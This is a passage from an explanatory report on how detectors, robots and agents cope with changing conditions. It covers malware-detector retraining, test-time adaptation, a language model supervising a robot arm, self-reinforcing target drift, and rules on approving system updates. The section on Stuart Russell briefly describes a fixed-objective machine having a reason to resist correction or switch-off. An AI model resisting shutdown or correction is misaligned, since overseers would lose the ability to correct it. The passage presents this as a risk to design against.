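If the system retrains only on the apps it defers, deferring too seldom leaves it with little new to learn from. In one test with a high penalty for deferring, DRMD deferred fewer than three apps a month, and its AUT was 53.7. When McFadden and colleagues used uncertainty sampling to top up the labels to 400 a month, its AUT rose to 71.6, although a standard detector with the same number of labels did 10.8 points better. A detector that is confidently wrong will seldom defer, so the operator shouldn't rely on deferrals alone to set the number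 of labels.

### Retraining and forgetting

The simplest way to update a detector is to retrain it at regular intervals. In *Is It Overkill?*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues used about 311,000 Android apps from 2015–2021 to compare a detector that was never retrained with detectors retrained every month on the previous three months of apps. F1 declined over the years for the unchanged detector but stayed high for those retrained monthly.

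They also tested whether a detector needs new features as well as new examples. For one version they chose a new set of 20,000 features every month, and for the other they kept the set chosen in early 2015. The two versions scored almost the same, even though only about 2,100 of the original features still appeared in any app by the end of 2021. The result also held for Windows malware. A farmer with a weeding machine may therefore be able to keep the same camera and measurements and just add pictures of the new weeds, as long as the old measurements still contain the necessary information.

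The experiment assumed that every recent app had a label. In a further test with less accurate labels, adding new features did make a difference.

Continual learning updates a detector step by step instead of starting again. This is cheaper, but training on new cases changes the weights that the detector used for old ones, and nothing in the new data corrects the damage. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. Haque and colleagues measured it by updating a neural network year by year and then testing it on every year. These are its average F1 scores at the end:

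| Data used for each update | Malware or harmless | Naming the malware family |
|---|---|---|
| New apps only | 73% | 13% |
| New apps and a store of old examples | 81% | 12% |
| All apps so far | 89% | 82% |

Forgetting was much worse when the network had to name the malware family, because each year's samples included only some of the 154 families in the test. The store held 200 apps per update, very few for so many families.

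When the task was to tell malware from harmless apps, the network trained only on new apps scored 83% after the 2024 update and 73% after the 2025 one. LAMDA has just 23 malicious apps from 2025, so the network probably learned a lot about harmless apps and very little about malware from the last update. A pest-control device that had nearly eliminated its target would provide similarly one-sided data.

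Detectors can do well after forgetting old data. Chen and colleagues' detectors discarded everything older than three months and still did well, because they were always tested on the following month. McFadden and colleagues found that DRMD's score on later apps rose by 0.3 to 15 points when it retrained only on recent data. In the case with the largest gain, though, it also deferred nearly three times as many apps and so received many more labels.

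Whether to keep old data depends on whether old targets might come back. Spammers return to words they had dropped, and weed seeds can lie in the soil for years. For targets like these, an operator should include old examples in each retraining, even if that slightly lowers the system's score on next month's cases.

### Features that stay useful

A detector needs fewer updates if it relies on features that remain useful over time. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TIF*, found that some features continued to separate malware from harmless apps for years. For example, a command that lets an app run other programs remained much more common in malware. But ordinary training produced detectors that relied on less stable features.

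Their method divides the training apps by month and treats each month as a separate environment. The network first learns to tell malware from harmless apps within each month. Training then adds a penalty if adjusting the network's output for a particular month would reduce its errors there. A feature that is useful in January but misleading in June triggers the penalty, so the network learns to rely on it less. The penalty is a version of IRM, which did badly on photographs from new wildlife cameras.

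For detectors trained on apps from 2014, the method raised AUT from 0.859 to 0.928 in 2015, a gain of 8%. By 2023 the gain had shrunk to 4%, from 0.638 to 0.665. T-stability, another method that Zheng and colleagues tested, restrains features whose usefulness varies over time. It lowered AUT by 4% in 2015 but raised it by about 12% in 2022. An operator who can retrain every year would gain more from the first method, while T-stability might suit a device that will go years without an update.

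Zheng and colleagues counted how often a detector needed retraining between 2015 and 2021 to keep its F1 above 90%. An existing continual-learning system retrained 65 times without their method and 38 times with it. Each retraining used 100 labels, so the total fell from 6,500 to 3,800. But the system decided when to retrain by calculating F1 from the correct labels for each month's apps. As Zheng and colleagues acknowledge, an operator wouldn't have those labels, so the real saving would depend on how well a monitor could judge when to retrain without them.

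### Checking the new version

Retraining can make a detector worse, so the operator has to test each new version before relying on it. The test should include recent cases that weren't used for retraining, old targets that might return, and the non-targets that a mistake would harm most.

A small test can't measure a new detector's miss rate precisely. If the detector misses 1 of 20 malicious apps, its measured miss rate is 5%, but the true rate could plausibly be as high as 25%. With 10 misses out of 200, the plausible range narrows to between about 2% and 9%. If a tenth of incoming apps are malicious, finding 200 malicious ones by random sampling means labelling about 2,000 apps, which takes 25 days at 80 a day.

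Comparing the new version with the old one takes fewer labels. The operator can run both on the same apps and label only those on which they disagree, because when they agree, both are right or both are wrong. If the new version is right in 60 of 80 disagreements, it is very likely better. The comparison doesn't reveal malware that both versions miss, so it can't replace the random check.

Attackers may also tamper with the data used for updates, so at least some test cases should come from sources that outsiders can't influence.

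For a device that kills, the safest check is to run the new version without firing. The guidance for Australian land managers already requires this before anyone arms a Felixer. However, the manufacturer upgraded the firmware 11 times during the 30-month desert trial, about once every 12 weeks. Repeating the check for two months in photo-only mode after each upgrade would have left the devices armed for only about a quarter of the time.

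## Can an agent adapt while it is acting?

Retraining with human labels can take weeks, but an agent that adapted while acting might need only seconds. In test-time adaptation, a system adapts itself during use, without new human labels. The agent therefore has to learn about the change from its own predictions, its recent experience, or a second model that monitors it.

### Adapting by becoming more certain

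The dominant method adjusts a model so that its predictions on new data become more certain, according to *Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse* (2026). Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), in *Tent*, measured uncertainty by entropy:

H(ŷ) = −Σ p(ŷ_c) log p(ŷ_c)

where p(ŷ_c) is the probability the model gives to class c, and the sum covers all the classes. If a weeding machine gives a plant a 50% chance of being a weed, the entropy is 0.69, the highest possible with two classes (using natural logarithms). At 70% it is 0.61, and at 99% it is 0.06. The correct answer doesn't appear in the formula, so the machine can calculate entropy without labels.

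Lower entropy often goes with fewer mistakes. On damaged photographs, Wang and colleagues found that the more certain predictions were more often right. Their method, Tent, repeats four steps:

1. The model receives a batch of new cases, typically 64 or 128 images. It replaces the averages and spreads of its internal features, saved from training, with those of the new batch.
2. It makes its predictions and calculates their entropy.
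3. It works out how small changes to each feature's scale and offset would affect the entropy, and makes the changes that reduce it. These settings are less than 1% of the network's parameters, and the rest stay fixed.
4. It uses the new settings on the next batch.

On small photographs with severe noise, blur and similar damage, Tent cut the error from 40.8% to 14.3%. Its first step, measuring the features again, cut the error to 17.3% on its own, so most of the gain came from that step rather than from making the model more certain. For example, if a dirty lens darkens every picture, subtracting the new average removes much of the effect.

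Tent increased the error when the shift was larger. A network trained on handwritten digits and tested on house numbers in street photographs had an error of 71.3% without Tent and 79.8% with it.

### Becoming more certain of a mistake

The weed-killing machine that relies mainly on colour shows how this can happen. It scores the recoloured weed at −0.4, so it leans towards "crop". To become more certain, it has to push the score further below zero by relying more on colour or less on shape. It scores the crop plant in the weed's old colour at +0.4, so it leans towards "weed", and becoming more certain requires the same adjustment. Both mistakes therefore make the machine rely more on colour, the shortcut that caused them.

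*ZeroSiam* (2025) describes two ways a model can reduce its entropy without learning anything useful. One is to inflate all its scores. If the machine multiplied the score behind a 70% prediction by five, its confidence would rise to 99% with no change in the verdict, and a confidence threshold would no longer flag it. The other is to shift every prediction towards the same class, until the model gives the same answer to every input with full confidence.

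*CAMA* (2026) proves that the second failure follows once every case in a batch has the same top-ranked class. As the entropy approaches zero, that class's share of the predictions must approach 100%.

A device that rarely encounters its target could easily receive such a batch. In the desert trial at Sturt, each Felixer recorded roughly three passing animals a night, so a batch of 64 would take about three weeks to collect and would include about four cats or foxes. If a camera model missed all four, adapting in this way would raise its confidence that nothing in the images is a target.

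The standard remedy is to leave unreliable cases out of the adaptation. *Beyond Model Adaptation at Test Time* (2024) reports that one such method, EATA, came from the finding that adapting on high-entropy cases, where the model is uncertain, can hurt performance. But with this filter, the system still adapts on confident mistakes. Another method, DeYO, also checks how much a prediction changes when the shapes in the image are destroyed. If a machine still answers "crop" after someone scrambles the picture of a leaf, it probably wasn't using the leaf's shape. This check helps with the recoloured weed only because its designers assumed that shape matters.

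A third remedy is to reset the model to its original state at regular intervals, which limits how far it can go wrong. Resetting also discards anything useful the model has learned, and *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) shows accuracy dropping sharply after each reset.

### Adapting through memory

An agent can also adapt while all its weights stay fixed, if it has a memory of recent observations and actions. The method depends on how the agent trained:

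1. In each training trial, the agent faces a new variant of the task, such as a different maze or a more slippery floor. Nobody tells it which variant it has.
2. It keeps its memory throughout the trial, sometimes over several attempts, and starts the next trial with an empty one.
3. No single fixed behaviour suits every variant, so training favours agents that use their early experience to work out the conditions.
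4. In use, new experience changes the memory, and the memory changes what the agent does next.

Suppose a weeding robot has trained on both firm and muddy ground. Its wheels slip on 80% of moves in mud and 20% on firm ground, and the two kinds of ground are equally likely at the start. Each slip multiplies the odds of mud by 0.8/0.2 = 4, so after three slips in a row the odds are 64 to 1, a probability of about 98%. A trained network may not perform this calculation, but training favours behaviour that approximates it.

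The robot can be slow to notice a second change. Each move without a slip divides the odds that the ground is slippery by four. If the robot assumes that the ground never changes, it needs three such moves to get back to even odds after three slips, and 30 such moves after 30 slips. An agent trained on ground that changed partway through a trial could learn to give old evidence less weight.

*A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers have tested such agents. RL², from 2016, trained in mazes of 5 by 5 squares and was then tested in unfamiliar mazes, some of them 9 by 9. PSBL, from 2024, was tested on simulated walking robots whose mass and friction were outside the training range. The survey lists what each experiment changed but doesn't compare the scores, so it doesn't show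 how well the agents adapted.

Memory helps only if different conditions produce different experiences and the agent has learned how to respond to them. The world models described earlier failed on new block shapes because their recordings contained no information about how those shapes move.

### A language model that watches the robot

In *RoboThink* (November 2026), Zhang, Jin and colleagues paired a fast robot policy with a slower language model that supervises it. Most of their tests used Fast-WAM, a policy that controls a robot arm from camera images, with Claude Opus 5.5 as the supervisor. In simulation, they added a hidden offset to every movement command, so the hand kept sliding and twisting away from where the policy sent it. They call this "drift", although the offset doesn't build up over time.

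The system works as follows:

1. The policy plans a series of movements and carries out the first ten.
2. After each of the first three series, and then after every fourth, the supervisor receives recent camera images, the user's request, and a table of commanded and actual movements. The robot waits about eight seconds for its answer.
3. The supervisor estimates the direction and rough size of the offset. A template turns the estimate into advice, such as "push back moderately to the robot's right".
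4. The policy receives the advice as an extra input and follows it until the next call. Its weights stay fixed.

In one example, the policy commanded the hand to move 8.5 centimetres left with almost no roll, but the hand moved 9.8 centimetres and rolled 7 degrees. The supervisor concluded from two such series of movements that the motors had a constant bias.

The policy first had to learn to use the advice. When Zhang and colleagues added it to the original policy's instructions, success under a random offset fell from 42% to 16%. They then trained the part of the policy that produces movements on 840 practice episodes. The correct answer was the policy's own plan minus the supervisor's estimate of the offset. In half of the training examples, they substituted advice about a different offset and changed the answer to match, so the policy could get these right only by using the advice.

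| Simulated test | Policy alone | With supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| No offset | 96% | 89% |
| Constant offset | 9% | 87% |
| Random offset, fixed during each attempt | 42% | 84% |
| Constant offset that reverses mid-task | 9% | 71% |
| Random offset that changes mid-task | 39% | 72% |
| Visually altered scenes (LIBERO-Plus), with a random offset | 22% | 58% |
| Events during the task (LIBERO-MAX), with a random offset | 4% | 20% |

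False alarms from the supervisor lowered success by 7 percentage points when nothing was wrong. When the offset reversed, a supervisor with the usual instructions reported the change one call late, and success was 51%. Success rose to 71% after the researchers added a sentence saying that the offset might change and asking for the most recent one.

The test in altered scenes doesn't clearly show adaptation to new lighting or camera angles. Both systems also faced a random offset, and correcting that offset could account for most of the rise from 22% to 58%.

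Zhang and colleagues gave one of their supervisors only the table of movements and no images, yet success was 78% under the constant offset and 76% under the random one. For this kind of fault, most of the useful information is in the difference between what the policy commanded and what the robot did.

The supervisor could also correct a robot that was doing the wrong task. When the user changed the request after the robot had started, the policy completed the new task in only 7% of attempts. If the robot first retraced its movements with its gripper open, the policy succeeded in 91%. Retracing works only for actions a robot can reverse.

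### Changes during a task

*LIBERO-MAX* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark with the same lead researchers as RoboThink, ran each simulated task twice, with identical movements up to a certain moment. One run then continued normally, while the other was interrupted by an event, such as the target moving, the camera shifting or an obstacle appearing. Any difference in the results therefore came from the event.

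All 14 policies tested did worse after an event, by 11.0 to 25.7 percentage points. With no hidden offset, Fast-WAM succeeded in 42% of tasks without an event and 24% with one. In the RoboThink test, the same kind of policy faced both an offset and an event, and supervision brought its success rate to 20%. That is about what we would expect if the supervisor cancelled most of the offset but did little about the event, though the two set-ups may differ in other ways. Zhang and colleagues note that the supervisor can't give the policy a skill it lacks.

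*LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) separates 22 changes made before a task from 20 made during it. Across 17 policies, changes made during a task lowered success by an average of 26.5 points, and changes made beforehand lowered it by about 32. The two sets aren't equally severe, so this doesn't show that earlier changes are harder to handle.

A few changes appear in both sets, so they can be compared more closely. A policy called LingBot-VA succeeded in 57% of attempts when an object's destination was moved beforehand, but only 29% when it was moved during the task. For camera changes, the order was reversed, at 6% beforehand and 61% during the task, so an operator can't use one kind of test to predict results in the other. Moving the destination during the task can spoil a movement already under way, while a robot may already have finished the difficult part when its camera shifts.

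Observing more often has not consistently improved success. In one *LIBERO-Pro2.0* experiment, five policies averaged 21.6% success when they finished each planned series of movements before observing again. Their average rose to 24.1% when they observed halfway through the series but fell to 19.2% when they observed after every eighth of it. No observation interval removed the loss in *LIBERO-MAX* either.

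Some policies receive new information but hardly use it. After the target object moved, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 5.4% of attempts with live camera images and in none when researchers froze the images just before the move. In undisturbed tasks, live images raised the same policy's success rate by 51.5 percentage points.

The best reaction to a disturbance also depends on the policy. Pausing raised success by 19 to 28 points for four of the five policies but lowered it by 16 points for the fifth, OpenVLA-OFT. Replaying movements from an undisturbed run lowered the average success of all five.

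### Learning between attempts

*RoboFoundry* (Liang, Liao and colleagues, 2026) lets a language model revise its own instructions, memory files and skills while its weights stay fixed. After a failure, the system looks for the cause in its record of the attempt, edits the relevant file and tries again. If the edit works, the system may turn it into a general rule. For example, after a simulated robot kept trying to pick up an object that was out of reach, the system added a rule that the robot should move closer before retrying.

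The system checks a general rule against records of past repairs to other tasks. But the same language model does the checking, so it may approve a rule that contains its own mistake.

RoboFoundry averaged a 91.9% success rate on LIBERO-PRO, a benchmark that changes object positions and task instructions. The best comparable system averaged 87.8%. When the simulator gave RoboFoundry the objects' exact positions, its average rose to 98.7%, so most of its remaining failures came from locating objects, which revised instructions may not fix.

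Liang and colleagues also tested physical robots. In a task with nesting dolls, RoboFoundry succeeded in seven of ten trials, compared with three of ten for the robot policy alone. With so few trials, the difference could be due to chance. The system used its early failures to add checks on alignment and progress. It changed itself only between trials, so it did not adapt while it was acting.

### Measuring adaptation

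Two agents can have the same average performance after a change even if one recovers and the other keeps getting worse. Wibowo and colleagues therefore put performance on a scale from 0 to 1 and measure three things separately:

- **Immediate loss** is the change from the last measurement before the shift to the first one after it, before the agent has learned from the new conditions.
- **Recovery time** runs from the shift until performance climbs from its lowest point to a chosen target. If it never gets there, the recovery time is the whole observation period.
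- **Final performance** is the level at the end of that period.

They also combine several measures in a shift adaptation score:

SAS = √(Z_final × Z_end) / [1 + (T_rec / H_post)(1 − Δ_rec)(1 − Z_end)]

Here Z_end is final performance, T_rec is recovery time, H_post is the length of the observation period, and Δ_rec is the rise from the lowest point to the end. Despite its name, Z_final is the average performance after the shift, moved part of the way towards the average before the shift.

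Wibowo and colleagues used the score to compare three standard learning algorithms, DQN, A2C and PPO, in a simple game where an agent has to reach a goal on a grid. After 250 episodes they changed one part of the game, then let the agents keep learning for another 150. These are the average scores from five runs:

| What changed | DQN | A2C | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's view shifted by one square | 0.530 | 0.578 | **0.733** |
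| Obstacles began to move | **0.837** | 0.446 | 0.386 |
| The agent started from another side | 0.449 | **0.716** | 0.569 |
| The software rounded the values used to choose actions | 0.756 | 0.736 | **0.777** |
| The rewards changed in size | **0.657** | 0.605 | 0.544 |

No method was best under every kind of change, though some of the differences were small compared with the variation between runs. DQN did far better than PPO with moving obstacles, so a developer who tested only that change would miss PPO's advantage when the view shifted.

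An agent that loses more performance after a shift can still get a higher combined score. Suppose two agents both average 0.5 after a shift, but one averaged 0.9 before it and the other 0.5. Z_final is 0.63 for the first and 0.50 for the second. The separate measurements are more useful to an operator who needs to know how much harm a change will cause.

Those measurements also need careful reading because Wibowo and colleagues calculated success as a moving average over 50 episodes, so the first episode after a shift could change it by at most 0.02. When DQN's view shifted, its recorded success immediately fell by only 0.016, but it later dropped to 0.17. Success averaged 0.44 over the 150 episodes after the shift, down from 0.96 before it. That is about 78 extra failures, and probably more, since the moving average at first still included successes from before the shift.

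### One irreversible action and no feedback

In a game, an agent can fail 78 times and start again. For a Felixer, a long recovery time would mean more dead animals.

A missed target also gives the device almost nothing to learn from. The robot arm in the RoboThink tests could compare its commanded movement with its actual one, and the agents in the grid game received a reward or penalty. A Felixer that ignores a cat only records another animal it didn't fire at. In the muddy-ground example, each slip changed the odds because slips were more common in mud. If a missed cat and a correctly ignored wallaby are equally likely to produce a given record, collecting more of those records doesn't change the odds.

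Time is another obstacle, because the language model took about eight seconds to answer, while the early Felixers decided and fired in under 200 milliseconds. A supervisor could still review photographs between animals, and a malware detector could delay a doubtful app's installation for eight seconds. But the supervisor would need evidence that the narrower system lacked, such as a picture from another angle or a record of what the app did when it ran.

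RoboThink can also wait until a second attempt to use its supervisor. When the policy failed under a constant offset and tried again from the same starting position, the success rate after two tries was 84% with the supervisor's help and 7% without it. This relies on a simulator to detect the failure and put everything back in place, but the poisoning of an animal can't be reset this way.

These methods are more relevant to faults in the machine than to changes in the target. At Sturt, a mechanical fault delayed some Felixer shots, which a supervisor could detect by comparing the time of the firing command with the time the gel came out. At another site, a rock blocked a device's lower beam, which a supervisor could detect by noticing that the beam stayed blocked with no animal there. A camera behind a weed-killing machine's nozzle could show that the spray was landing 2 centimetres to the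 left, and the machine could correct its aim. But if the machine had mistaken a crop plant for a weed, the camera would only show that the spray had hit the plant it was aimed at.

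## Who should decide when the definition of the target changes?

A weed-killing machine that corrects its aim still sprays the plants its designers meant it to spray. If it changes its rule for recognising weeds, it may be adjusting to a familiar weed that now has red leaves, or it may be changing which plants count as weeds.

Whether a red-leaved plant is the old weed is a question of fact that a botanist can settle without knowing who owns the field. Whether clover is a weed depends on what the farmer wants, and no number of clover photographs could have shown that the farmer would decide to keep it as ground cover. Both changes are made by adjusting the machine's rule, so a system that adjusts its own rule can change what counts as a weed while appearing only to correct how it identifies the old one.

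### How a machine can teach itself the wrong target

Suppose a weeding machine recognises weeds by leaf width. It starts with a typical width of 10 millimetres and sprays every plant whose leaf width is within 4 millimetres of the typical width. After each season, it resets the typical width to the average leaf width of the plants it sprayed.

Each season the field contains 600 weeds and 1,600 crop plants. Of the weeds, 100 have leaves 10 millimetres wide, 100 have leaves of 12 millimetres, 100 of 14 and 300 of 16. Of the crop plants, 400 have leaves 18 millimetres wide, 800 have leaves of 20 millimetres and 400 of 22.

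| Season | Typical width (mm) | Weeds sprayed, of 600 | Crop plants sprayed, of 1,600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 300 | 0 |
| 2 | 12.0 | 600 | 0 |
| 3 | 14.0 | 600 | 400 |
| 4 | 15.6 | 500 | 400 |
| 5 | 16.2 | 400 | 1,200 |
| 6 | 18.4 | 300 | 1,600 |

The first update improves the machine, which starts to catch the wide-leaved weeds it used to miss. The second update is also 2 millimetres, but it brings the narrowest crop plants into range. The machine then counts those plants as weeds in the next average, which moves the typical width closer to the crop's. By the sixth season it sprays the whole crop and half the weeds, although nobody decided to treat the crop as a weed.

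A monitor that compares new plants with old ones would detect nothing wrong, since the field has the same mix every year. The machine's confidence wouldn't help either, because its only labels are its own classifications. Test-time adaptation carries the same risk. A person could easily catch the mistake. In the third season, 400 of the 1,000 sprayed plants are crop, so someone who checked ten sprayed plants at random would have a 99% chance of finding at least one crop plant.

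### Russell's case against fixed objectives

One response is to forbid such machines from learning. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, thinks the fixed objective is itself the problem. He argues in his book *Human Compatible* (2019) that people can't write down everything they care about, so any objective they give a machine will leave something out. A machine that treats the objective as complete will sacrifice whatever is missing if that raises its score, and a more capable machine will find more ways to do so. It also has a reason to resist correction, because it scores nothing once someone switches it off.

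Russell would instead build machines that aim to satisfy human preferences but are uncertain what those preferences are. Such a machine has a reason to let people overrule it, which he and three colleagues analysed in 2017 as the "off-switch game".

For example, suppose a sprayer comes to an unfamiliar plant. It estimates an 80% chance that spraying would gain the farmer 10 points and a 20% chance that it would lose the farmer 20. Spraying at once is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4 points on average. If the sprayer asks first, and the farmer allows spraying only when it is right, the average is 0.8 × 10 = 8. Asking is still better if the farmer answers wrongly less than a third of the time. A sprayer that was certain of the 10 points would calculate no benefit from asking.

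The part of the argument about missing information applies to the Felixer, because the designers' rule left out Tasmanian devils and the device followed the rule as if it were complete. The part about resisting correction has little bearing, since a Felixer can't plan and so can't try to keep itself switched on.

### Treating the stated reward as evidence

Uncertainty is useful only if the machine is uncertain about the right things. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017), which Russell co-wrote, proposes a way to identify them. The agent treats the reward its designers wrote as evidence about the reward they intended, interpreted in light of the conditions they had in mind when they wrote it.

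In their main example, an engineer called Alice programs a robot to reach a target quickly, preferring dirt paths to grass. She never considers lava, so her reward doesn't penalise it. A robot that takes the reward literally will drive through lava if that is the shortest way. But a reward that penalised lava heavily would have produced the same behaviour in the lava-free places Alice was thinking of, so her choice of reward is no evidence that lava is safe.

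The formula for the robot's beliefs is

P(w = w\* | w̃, M̃) ∝ [exp(β w·φ̃) / Z̃(w)] × P(w)

Here w\* is the set of weights in the intended reward, such as the penalty for each square of grass, and w is one candidate for it. Alice wrote the weights w̃, and M̃ is the training environment. φ̃ counts the features, such as squares of dirt and grass, that the robot would cross in training if it followed Alice's reward. The product w·φ̃ is the score that this behaviour would earn if w were what she intended. β measures how good the robot assumes she is at writing rewards, and P(w) is the prior, the probability of w before the robot takes her reward into account. Z̃(w) adds up the same exponential for every reward she could have written, so that a candidate doesn't become more probable just by scoring all behaviour highly.

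A small case shows what the formula does. The training map has two routes to the target, one over 10 squares of dirt and the other over 6 squares of grass, and Alice's reward sends the robot over the dirt. Under candidate A, dirt costs 1 point a square and grass costs 3, so the routes cost 10 and 18 points. Under candidate B, every square costs 1 point, so they cost 10 and 6. If β is 0.5 and Alice could have written a reward favouring either route, the probability that she would favour dirt is

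under A: e⁻⁵ / (e⁻⁵ + e⁻⁹) ≈ 98%

under B: e⁻⁵ / (e⁻⁵ + e⁻³) ≈ 12%

If A and B were equally likely beforehand, A now has a probability of about 89%. If we trusted Alice's skill more and set β = 1, the probability would be 98%.

We can split A into two versions, one with no penalty for lava and one with a penalty of 100 points a square. Training has taught the robot about grass but nothing about lava, because no training route crosses it. Both versions therefore give every training route the same score, and the formula leaves the odds between them unchanged from the prior.

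It then has to act on those beliefs. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had it draw a sample of candidate rewards and choose the path with the best worst-case score:

path = the ξ that maximises min w·φ(ξ), over the sampled w

where φ(ξ) counts the features along path ξ. Suppose a shortcut crosses three squares of dirt and three of lava, while a detour crosses 12 of dirt. Taken literally, Alice's reward makes the shortcut cheaper, at 3 points against 12. In the worst case, the shortcut costs 303 points, so the robot takes the detour.

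In simulated grid worlds, robots using this method entered lava less often than robots that followed the stated reward literally. The method also helped in one test where two sensors agreed about every square in training, but later one registered lava as the target and the other registered it as grass. The robot using the method went to a target on which both sensors agreed.

The weed-killing machine that learned to rely on colour could use the same reasoning, since a rule based on shape would have fit its training data equally well. It would then spare the new crop variety, because the two rules classify it differently. But they also classify the recoloured weed differently, so the machine would spare that too. This kind of caution prevents false alarms but doesn't find the changed target.

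### What the method needs to know in advance

The prior has to give some probability to a reward close to the intended one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues considered only rewards that multiply each feature by a weight and add up the results. They point out that if the robot received each terrain as a mixture of red, green and blue, probably no such sum would represent what Alice wants.

The features must also distinguish the new thing from familiar ones. In a harder test, the robot had no feature labelled "lava", only 50 measurements of each square. Alice's reward came from 1,000 examples of dirt, grass and target squares, and lava covered 5% of the test maps. The method still helped the robot avoid lava, because lava's measurements were unusual. The method did worse when a classifier first labelled every square as dirt, grass or target, because the classifier could label lava as the target,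 and that label left out the unusual measurements.

The formula also assumes that designers' errors are random. Real designers may repeatedly forget the same sort of thing, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left such systematic errors for later work.

Even when the robot has the right beliefs, caution can stop it from doing anything useful. A worst-case planner avoids everything unfamiliar, so it would avoid an unexpected pot of gold as well as lava. Its behaviour also depends on what it compares each path with. If the starting position always counts as zero, the robot stays put whenever it is very unsure about the alternatives. Comparing paths with the average behaviour from training worked best in these experiments, but the test maps were similar enough to the training map for the robot to find a familiar kind of route.

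Doing nothing isn't always safe. If a malware detector takes no action, the app installs, so its designers have to decide which default does less harm.

One option is for the system to ask people. In *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), Mindermann, Shah and colleagues had the system choose the most informative comparisons between possible reward functions and put them to its designer. This did substantially better than the original method in test environments, and the system could infer complicated rewards from questions about simple ones. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) lets designers write a separate reward for each environment and treats each as evidence about one common reward, which made the designers' work easier and improved the results. Both methods still require someone to think of the environment or answer the question, and a designer who had never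 heard of Tasmanian devils could not do either.

### The case for a fixed, narrow target

The opposing view is that people should set a fixed target narrow enough to test and make every later change themselves. A test result applies to the rule the testers examined. If the weeding machine had passed its test in the second season, when it sprayed every weed and no crop, that result would have been wrong after the next update.

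The US Department of Defense's directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) includes this idea among its principles. AI must have "explicit, well-defined uses", and the department must test it within those uses throughout its life. A fixed rule also makes responsibility clearer. Someone approved the Felixer's height limits and can explain them, whereas nobody approved the 18.4-millimetre leaf. And a rule that doesn't learn in use can't pick up errors from its own mistakes or from data an opponent has tampered with.

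Some targets suit a fixed definition better than others. The ICRC notes that armed forces typically use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, which are military objects by nature. Other objects become legitimate targets only through their purpose or use. A civilian truck may carry ammunition in the morning and bread in the afternoon, and a weapon can't tell which from a stored profile of the truck's shape. A person's status can also change just before a strike, for instance if a soldier surrenders.

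A system with a fixed rule can miss targets that have changed, as the malware detectors did with most new malware after years without an update. Whether to keep the rule fixed therefore depends on how fast the target changes, how quickly people can approve an update, and whether a wrong action does more harm than a missed target. Malware changes fast, and a user can usually reinstall an app that a detector blocked by mistake, which favours frequent updates. The shape of a cat hardly changes, and a Felixer can't take back a dose of poison, so a fixed rule is easier to defend there.

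Russell's argument is strongest for general-purpose agents, because their designers can't list every situation the agents will meet. Under both positions, a machine with one narrow job would respond to an unfamiliar case in much the same way, by holding back and referring it to a person.

### What the European Union requires

The main duties in the EU's AI Act concern "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring or built into certain regulated products. Before selling one, the provider (usually the developer) must put it through a conformity assessment, a check that it meets the Act's requirements. Providers assess most stand-alone systems themselves, but an independent body assesses some others, including those in products that already need outside certification.

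Article 43 of the EU AI Act requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification", which is a change that the first assessment didn't foresee and that either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. If a system keeps learning after sale, changes to the system and its performance don't count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and recorded them in the technical documentation.

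Article 15 addresses the problem in the leaf-width example. Providers of high-risk systems that keep learning must eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs. The Act doesn't prescribe a particular test for this.

These requirements don't apply yet. The EU postponed them through an amendment called the Digital Omnibus, which was in force by late July 2026, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and biometrics, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

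A system already on the market before the Act's high-risk rules start to apply generally falls under them only if its design later changes significantly. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* confirms that this cut-off moves with the new deadlines. The exemption may give some operators a reason to leave an outdated system alone even when an update would serve its users better.

### Approving changes to medical AI in advance

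In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets a manufacturer of medical AI seek approval for future changes along with the device itself by submitting a "predetermined change control plan". Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2024) explains that the manufacturer can then make the authorised changes without a new marketing application. The current version of the guidance is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025).

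According to Vecchione's *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, a plan should describe the intended changes, explain how the manufacturer will develop, validate and introduce them, and assess their effects. The FDA therefore approves the tests for the changes as well as the changes themselves. The manufacturer later runs those tests and can release the update only if it passes.

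The changes have to keep the device within its intended use. For example, a plan could cover retraining a tumour detector on images from a new scanner, but the manufacturer would have to go back to the FDA if it wanted the same software to diagnose a different disease. Of the four approaches compared here, this one separates a new guise from a new target most clearly, although it relies on the manufacturer to foresee the new guise.

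### Changes to American weapons

The Department of Defense's directive requires senior officials to approve many autonomous weapons twice, once before formal development and again before they enter service. The under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering give the first approval, together with the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. For the second, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research and engineering.

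A modified weapon needs both approvals again if it differs so much from the approved version that the earlier review no longer covers it. The differences can be in its algorithms, missions, operating environments, intended targets or the countermeasures it is likely to face. The directive therefore covers a familiar target in disguise as well as a new target. For example, if an American weapon were approved to attack unpainted trucks on its own, painting zebra stripes on the trucks could be enough to require a new review.

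A change too small to need senior approval can still require retesting. After a weapon's first operational tests, any further change needs suitable testing to show that it hasn't weakened critical safety features. Testers must also examine each new or revised operating state (a condition the system can be in) as the department's test director requires. Changes to how the weapon moves between states may require another test of the whole system. To gain approval under the directive, the developer must also show that people can reprogram the weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour.

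Several kinds of system don't need the senior review, including weapons that attack only targets an operator has selected and supervised defences that shoot down incoming missiles. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review when there is an urgent military need. The directive doesn't apply to mines or cyber tools. It also doesn't require a person to approve each strike, though many people believe it does. Horowitz (2025) calls this belief a myth in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*.

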